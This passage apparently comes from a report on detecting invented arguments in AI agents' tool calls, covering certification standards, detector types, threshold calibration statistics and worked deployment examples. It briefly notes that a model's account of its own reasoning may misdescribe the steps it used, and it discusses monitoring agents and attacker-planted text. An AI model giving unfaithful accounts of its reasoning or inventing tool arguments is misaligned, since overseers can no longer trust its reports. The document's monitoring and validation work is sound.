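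The tool-call requirements mainly limit what an agent is authorised to do. D004 covers unauthorised actions, restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. It arguably does not cover an agent that guesses a flight date and then calls an approved booking function within its spending limit. The parameter checks in D003 might find the guess if they compare the date with the conversation, but a simple schema check would satisfy the wording and miss it. D002 concerns hallucinated outputs, but the standard does not specify whether a tool-call argument counts as an output. A buyer who cares about invented arguments should therefore ask whether the outside testers looked for them.

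The examples under D001 have a similar weakness, because flagging low-confidence responses misses arguments that the model invents with high confidence. The standard suggests periodically reviewing false positives and false negatives for input filters but not for hallucination checks, where a review would be just as useful.

Accredited auditors, including the British standards and certification company BSI, examine the company's controls. AIUC wrote the standard, runs the recurring technical tests, decides who passes and issues the certificate. It discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods could create false confidence across the industry. It also stresses that a certificate for a model or its provider does not show that a particular deployment is safe. Published figures for a detector do not show this either.

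### Which detectors fit these requirements

Logging, independent validation and change control recur in most of these texts. Detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | Reason it can log | What an outside validator needs | When the agent's model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | The rule and the field that broke it | Code and logs | Usually no change to the rule |
| Model judge | A written explanation | Labelled cases and a fixed version of the judge | New measurements, no retraining |
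| Token entropy | A score | Token probabilities and labelled cases | A new threshold |
| Probe | A score | Hidden states, labelled cases and training data | New labels and retraining |
| Latent Critic | The name of the unsupported argument | The same as for a probe | New labels and retraining |

None of the texts covered here requires a detector to give a reason in words. A company can log a probe's score, threshold and version, which is enough to reconstruct why the software blocked a tool call. A readable reason mainly helps the people who handle the alarm or investigate a complaint months later. An investigator can check a reason such as "the user never gave a date" against the conversation, but with only a score of 0.83 can confirm no more than that it was above the threshold.

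A judge model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision point, but one of its annexes cautions that a model may describe steps other than those it used. AIUC therefore recommends relying on records of inputs, tool calls, results and approvals, and treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. This seems right, and it applies equally to a judge model. The judge should quote the passage that supports or contradicts the call, so that a person can check the verdict without trusting the explanation.

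Independent validation makes closed products less attractive but doesn't rule them out. A bank can run a closed judge on its own labelled tool calls and measure precision and recall without seeing the judge's weights. The bank cannot check whether the supplier trained the judge on similar test cases, or find out why it fails on certain tools. The supplier might also change the product after validation, though a contract that fixes the version, or at least requires notice of changes, would mostly solve this. A validator can examine an open probe more deeply, but only with access to the hidden states and the training labels.

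Change control adds work for any detector tied to one model. Yeats and colleagues trained their probes on 525 labelled calls per model. If labelling a call takes two minutes, a bank that changes its agent's model four times a year would need 70 hours of labelling a year, plus time for testing and approval. A judge or a rule check avoids the retraining, but every detector must be measured again when the model changes, so the difference in total work is smaller than it first appears.

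Precision is also poorly suited to triggering a formal review, because it changes with the base rate of hallucinations. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that should require approval. If a company measured performance by precision, an agent that hallucinates less could trigger a review of a detector that works as well as before. A company that reviews recall and the false-positive rate separately can tell whether the detector got worse or the agent got better.

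### Should there be minimum figures?

The best argument for fixed minimums is that without them, a company can choose a threshold its system already passes, even if it sets that threshold in advance. Two companies can then hold the same certificate while one catches 90% of its agent's errors and the other 40%, and a customer has no way of knowing. A published minimum would also give suppliers a clear target and spare small firms from working out their own.

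Regulators set minimum accuracy figures for some devices. Under US rules for one class of continuous glucose monitors, more than 85% of a monitor's readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the reference value. The manufacturer has to show this with 95% confidence. The rules set further limits for other ranges, so good results there can't make up for dangerous errors at low glucose.

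Glucose is easier to regulate than hallucination, though, because a laboratory can measure the true value and everyone agrees on what it means. Setting a minimum standard for hallucination detectors would be difficult for several reasons.

A minimum precision requirement for detectors would penalise agents that make fewer errors. At its strictest setting, the Latent Critic would just about reach 50% precision when 2.5% of calls are wrong. If the operator then reduced the error rate to 1%, precision would fall to 28% and the system would fail a 50% requirement. Such a rule would also forbid some useful detectors, such as one that only triggers a quick confirmation prompt.

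A minimum recall alone is too easy to meet. MiniCheck-7B reached 100% recall on code answers by flagging all of them. A rule could instead require a recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%, neither of which depends directly on the base rate. The best detector on ToolHACE would pass, with a recall of about 98% and a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. But it was trained on ToolHACE's own training data, and the F1 of the best detectors fell by half in Russian. A regulator would need separate, secret and regularly updated test sets for each field and language, and would have to decide whether a lucky guess counts as an error.

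Limiting the error rate after checks would make more sense than requiring a minimum recall. In the payment example with a 5% base rate, about 1.1% of the payments that the detector let through were wrong. Another agent that makes errors in 1% of its payments does slightly better without a detector. A limit of 1.1% would accept both, while a minimum recall would force the second agent's operator to buy a detector it may not need.

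A limit on remaining errors also has a loophole, because a system can meet it by blocking nearly everything. MedGuard, for example, prevented all of one model's unsafe changes to patient records but also blocked many tasks the model would otherwise have completed. The limit would need an accompanying figure for completed tasks, and probably a stricter level for the most harmful errors.

Fixed minimums are easiest to justify for narrow checks with an exact answer, such as whether a cited case exists, whether a record belongs to the right patient, or whether a refund went through. Code can test these against a complete database, so a regulator could reasonably demand recall close to 100%. For questions of meaning, such as whether a case supports an argument, mandatory disclosure seems better for now. Suppliers would have to publish recall, the false-positive rate, the base rate of errors in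 the test and how they define an error. A buyer could then estimate precision for its own agent and weigh it against its costs.

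## Setting and validating a detector for a given deployment

Many organisations run agents without knowing how often they are wrong. In a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals, 85% said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it, as Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports. More than half could not measure the quality of their agents' output. An operator who wants to choose a detector on evidence can go through these steps in order:

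1. Define the error so that two people would label the same calls the same way.
2. Estimate the base rate on real traffic.
3. Decide what the software does after an alarm.
4. Work out the precision at which that response pays.
5. Exclude detectors that lack the access, speed or records they need.
6. Set the threshold on one sample of labelled calls.
7. Test it on another sample.
8. Monitor the detector and recalibrate it after changes.

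### From the error to a shortlist

The definition has to settle the borderline cases, such as whether a lucky guess counts as an error.

The base rate should come from a random sample of real calls, taken after the simple rule checks have run. If 20 of 400 calls are wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.1% to 7.6%. For a detector that catches 75% of errors at a false-positive rate of 5%, precision could then be from 32% to 55%. Calls from the same task tend to share errors, so sampling one call per task is safer.

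A model judge can label many more calls than people can, but its own mistakes distort the result. If the judge flags a share q of the calls, has recall R and has a false-positive rate F, the corrected base rate is

b = (q − F) / (R − F)

Suppose the judge flags 2.9% of calls, R is 90% and F is 2%. The base rate is then about 1%. If F were 1.5%, the base rate would be 1.6%, and if F were 2.5%, it would be 0.5%. Measuring F to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 correct calls that people have checked. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about online content, where most of the human checking has to go into harmless items when violations are rare.

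The response to an alarm should depend on whether the action can be undone. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that could check a call, try it in a sandbox or ask a person to approve it. When the response depended on reversibility and expected harm, 7.0% of tasks had a seriously harmful side effect, compared with 15.5% when the agents could only run an extra check using the same amount of computation. The researchers assumed how well each response works, so the comparison is better evidence for the principle than for the exact percentages.

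The consequences of that response then determine the break-even precision. Even a modest requirement can be hard to meet. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, the best tools have a precision of about 16% if 2% of citations are fabricated.

Some operators instead set a limit on the errors that remain after checking. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the smallest share of outputs that any detector must then hold back as (b − a) / (1 − a), where b is the base rate of errors and a is the limit. Reducing errors from 5% to 1% means holding back at least 4% of calls, even with a perfect detector. If the deployment can't tolerate that many interruptions, the operator needs an agent that makes fewer errors.

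Access to the model usually narrows the choice of detectors. Probes, attention features and token probabilities can't be used with a closed model that returns only text. Speed matters less for most of these methods than for judges. Noël estimates that attention features add 10 to 50 milliseconds to a typical call. Rule checks need a record that contains the right value, such as an order history, and no detector can make up for a missing record.

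### How many labelled calls it takes

A detector that catches 18 of 20 errors has an estimated recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it caught 180 of 200, the interval would be 85% to 94%. When 5% of calls contain errors, finding 200 errors requires labelling about 4,000 randomly chosen calls.

Precision is easier to measure because every alarm counts. If the true precision were P, the chance that n independent alarms are all correct would be P^n. To show with 95% confidence that precision is at least P, this chance has to be at most 5%, so n must be at least log 0.05 / log P:

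| Precision to show | Alarms needed, all correct | Alarms needed, with one false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A detector is likely to pass such a test only if its precision is well above the requirement. A detector with a true precision of 99% would raise 59 correct alarms in a row only 55% of the time. But few deployments need 95% precision. If the break-even precision is 33%, 15 real errors among 30 alarms are enough.

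Noël suggests that a new model or set of tools needs only 50 to 100 labelled calls for calibration. At a 5% base rate, 100 calls contain about five errors. Even if the detector caught all five, its true recall could be as low as 48%. The sample is more useful for limiting false positives, because about 95 of the calls are correct. That is enough to guarantee a false-positive rate of about 3% at best. A sample of 50 has about 47 correct calls, which raises the limit to about 6%. Guaranteeing a limit of 1% takes 299 correct calls.

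The advice is therefore reasonable for setting a rough threshold on a detector that is already fixed, but not for showing that the detector catches most errors.

The simplest way to avoid choosing and testing a threshold on the same calls is to test it on a second sample. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an alternative for rules that decide when an agent should pass work to a person. It uses one pilot sample to select and approve a rule, with a stricter statistical test that accounts for the number of candidate rules.

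### A threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate

The obvious way to get a false-positive rate of 5% is to choose the threshold that flags 5% of the correct calls in a sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation didn't help. Their own method leaves a safety margin, and works for any detector that outputs a score:

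1. Collect n correct calls that played no part in training or choosing the detector.
2. Choose a limit α for the false-positive rate, and the risk δ of exceeding it.
3. For m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, calculate the chance that m or fewer of the n calls would lie above the threshold if the true rate were α:

 v(m) = Σ_{j=0}^{m} C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n−j)

4. Take the largest m for which v(m) is at most δ.
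5. Put the threshold at the (m + 1)th highest score, so that m calls lie above it.

With α and δ both at 5%, this gives:

| Correct calls in the sample | Calls allowed above the threshold | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 95 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 8 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

The method cannot guarantee a 5% limit with fewer than 59 correct calls. The minimum is log δ / log(1 − α), which falls to 45 if δ is raised from 5% to 10%, or to 29 if α is raised to 10% instead. Tong and colleagues list these two figures the wrong way round. A larger sample allows a looser threshold, which catches more errors.

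The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a useless detector can meet a 1% limit while catching almost nothing. To guarantee recall instead, an operator can apply the same steps to known errors, with the order of the scores reversed. For a recall of 95%, this takes at least 59 errors, or about 1,200 random calls if 5% of calls contain errors. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) similarly calibrates a hallucination detector on errors alone. To limit both kinds of mistake, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) adds a third outcome, "undecided". Its limits apply only to the cases the classifier decides, so a person would have to review the rest.

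Conformal methods also set thresholds from a calibration sample, but their guarantee is usually slightly weaker. The limit holds on average over many possible samples, so a particular deployment can exceed it. With 200 correct calls in the sample and a 5% target, the true rate would typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points.

Which cases count as correct in the sample also matters. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combine several uncertainty scores with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. But they calibrate on questions that the model answered correctly in at least 18 of 20 attempts, so the limit doesn't cover questions it answers correctly less often, where false alarms are probably more common.

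### What breaks the guarantee

These methods assume that the sampled calls are independent and that future correct calls resemble the ones in the sample. They don't assume a fixed base rate, so a limit on false alarms still holds if the agent simply makes more errors, but not if its correct calls start to look different.

*T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tool calls. Its detector is meant to flag calls made when no available tool fits the request. It combines token entropy with two signals from the hidden state, one for how uncertain the model is and one for how poorly the tools fit. The researchers set a conformal threshold for each of 14 set-ups of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, aiming to block 5% of necessary calls. They used 209 to 383 necessary calls per set-up and no examples of errors.

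On held-out calls from the Berkeley leaderboard, T-Lens blocked 6.3% of necessary calls and 56.4% of inappropriate ones. About 68% of the calls it blocked were inappropriate, compared with 21% for random blocking. If only 5% of calls were inappropriate, precision would fall to 32% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

Malagnino and colleagues then set the thresholds on requests written by experts and applied them to requests from real users, using the same models and detectors. T-Lens now blocked 18.8% of the necessary calls, almost four times the target, and token entropy blocked 15.5%. At a 5% base rate, T-Lens's precision could not exceed 22% even if it caught every error.

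Resetting the threshold using new necessary calls can bring the false-positive rate back to its target, but it doesn't restore recall. When thresholds were set to block exactly 5% of necessary calls on two other benchmarks, T-Lens caught 55% of the inappropriate calls on one and only 17% on the other.

Kotte found a similar problem when models extracted names from text or answered questions. Thresholds were calibrated on one dataset to keep errors to 10% of accepted outputs, but the error rate exceeded that limit in 14 of 16 transfers to another dataset. At least 40% of the outputs on every new dataset were wrong, so meeting the limit would have required holding back at least a third of all outputs.

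An overall limit can also hide failures in rare but important arguments. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates separate thresholds for different types of argument. The study concerns text planted by attackers, but the arithmetic applies to invented values too. Arguments such as payment accounts and email recipients made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit across all arguments could allow errors in 8% of this group. A separate limit needs enough examples of each type, because n examples cannot support a limit below 1 / (n + 1). A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 examples, and the study had between 0 and 22 for passwords and other credentials.

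### Estimating recall when people review only alarms

In live use, reviewers normally check only the outputs the detector flags. This lets them estimate precision but not recall, because nobody sees the errors it misses. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes a test's recall look too high.

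The remedy is to review a random sample of the calls without an alarm as well. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work out the statistics for software that searches patient records. Write a for the number of real errors among the alarms, U for the number of calls without an alarm, m for how many of those people review, and c for the errors they find. Then

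missed errors ≈ U × c / m

recall ≈ a / (a + U × c / m)

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and the detector flags 400, of which 200 are real errors. Reviewers also check 480 of the other 9,600 calls and find 5 errors. Each checked call represents 20 unflagged calls, so the detector missed about 100 errors and its recall is about 200 / 300, or 67%. Pooling the reviewed calls without weighting them would give a recall of 200 / 205, or 98%.

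The 95% confidence interval for recall is 46% to 82%. Reviewing four times as many calls and finding the same share of errors would narrow it to 58% to 75%. Even if reviewers found no errors in the 480 calls, there could still be as many as 71 among the 9,600, and recall could be as low as 74%.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) is an example of this problem. Its researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged agent runs per benchmark, but they struggled to find 100 real violations, and their recall estimates stayed imprecise.

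Reviewers can use their time better if misses cluster near the threshold. Tang and colleagues start with a purely random sample, and if its misses are concentrated in certain risk groups, they draw more of the remaining sample from those groups. In their simulations, this narrowed the intervals when the risk scores were informative and made little difference otherwise. Every unflagged call still needs a known chance of selection, or the weights will be wrong.

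### Monitoring and recalibration

The alarm rate is the easiest thing to monitor because it needs no labels. With a base rate of 5%, a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 85 calls would raise an alarm in a week of 1,000 calls, and more than about 112 would be unusual. Labelling some of the alarms from an unusual week would show whether the agent or the detector got worse. A drop in recall hardly changes the alarm rate when errors are rare, so the random reviews of unflagged calls have to continue.

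Reviewers should label some of the blocked calls too. Kotte proves that if an operator learns the outcomes only of outputs it let through, and conditions can change arbitrarily, no method can guarantee a limit on the error rate among those outputs unless it blocks everything.

Some changes call for new measurements straight away:

| Change | What probably shifts | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
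| New model behind the agent | Scores, base rate and types of error | Everything |
| New tool | Scores of correct calls to that tool | False-positive rate for that tool |
| New users or language | Wording of requests, scores and base rate | Threshold and base rate |
| New rule check before the detector | Easy errors disappear | Base rate and recall |

A provider might also change a model without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap test for this. It uses prompts on which the current model switches between two or three tokens even at temperature 0, whereas a changed model tends to return only one. With two equally likely tokens and ten samples from each version, the test has about a 0.1% chance of missing such a change and at most a 0.4% chance of a false alarm.

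Somebody also has to act on these signals. In the Splunk survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent.

### One agent in three deployments

Suppose a software company sells the same agent to a shop for refunds, a bank for payments and a hospital for drafting orders. All the numbers in this example are either assumed or calculated from assumed ones.

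The agent uses a closed model that returns only text, so all three customers run rule checks first and then a judge that gives each remaining call a score. The judge takes five seconds, which is acceptable in all three places. It has three possible settings:

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 75% | 3% |
| Wide | 90% | 15% |

The deployments differ as follows:

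| | Refunds | Bank payments | Hospital orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | Order number and amount against the order | Account and amount against the customer's message | Patient identity and dose range |
| Base rate after them | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Response to an alarm | A colleague reviews the refund | A second employee must approve | A warning on the draft before the doctor signs |
| Cost of a false alarm | $4 | $10 | 1 unit of harm |
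| Loss if an error gets through | $30 | The full payment | 500 units of harm |

**Refunds.** The reviewing colleague stops 90% of the wrong refunds. A true alarm thus prevents a loss of $27 but also costs $4 to review, which leaves $23. The break-even precision is 4 / 27, or 15%. For 10,000 refunds, the settings compare like this:

| Setting | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | Net gain |
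|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 49 | 67% | $2,104 |
| Middle | 150 | 294 | 34% | $2,274 |
| Wide | 180 | 1,470 | 11% | −$1,740 |

The middle setting is slightly better, but only if the base rate is above 1.7%. If the shop found 8 errors in 400 labelled refunds, the true rate could be from 0.9% to 3.9%. Telling 2% from 1.7% would take more than 8,000 labelled refunds, which would cost far more than the $170 at stake. The shop should choose the strict setting, which also needs only a third as many reviews. The shop needs at least 598 correct refunds to show with 95% confidence that the strict setting's false-positive rate is no more than 0.5%.

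**Bank payments.** The second employee stops 80% of the wrong payments. Since the loss is the full amount, the best setting depends on the size of the payment:

| Payment | Best setting |
|---|---|
| Below $75 | Rule checks only |
| $75 to $640 | Strict |
| $640 to $5,000 | Middle |
| $5,000 to $53,000 | Wide |
| Above $53,000 | A second employee approves every payment |

The wide setting's precision is only 1.2%, so the second employee would see about 83 correct payments for every wrong one and might start approving payments by habit. If that employee caught fewer than two thirds of the errors, the wide setting would prevent fewer losses than the middle one. The bank should start with the middle setting for all payments between $640 and $53,000, and try the wide one only after testing how well reviewers catch planted errors.

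The bank's main difficulty is validating recall. At a base rate of 0.2%, the bank would have to label about 29,500 random payments to find 59 errors. It can use past errors and artificial ones in a test system, but it should report those results separately, because artificial errors may be easier to detect.

**Hospital orders.** Doctors already notice half of the errors in a draft without any warning. The hospital expects warnings to raise this share, but by less when most of them are false:

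| Setting | Precision | Errors noticed after a warning | Net harm prevented per 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 90% | 9,950 units |
| Middle | 20% | 80% | 10,953 units |
| Wide | 6% | 60% | 3,015 units |

If doctors noticed 90% of flagged errors at every setting, the wide setting would be best, with 16,515 units. Under the attention rates assumed here, though, the hospital should use the middle setting and run simulated orders to measure the share of flagged errors that doctors notice. If that share is below about 77%, the strict setting is better.

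A pharmacist should check all rare and dangerous orders, whatever score the detector gives them. If the calibration sample contains only 22 chemotherapy orders, for example, the hospital cannot guarantee that the detector will miss errors in fewer than 1 in 23 (4.3%) of future chemotherapy orders.
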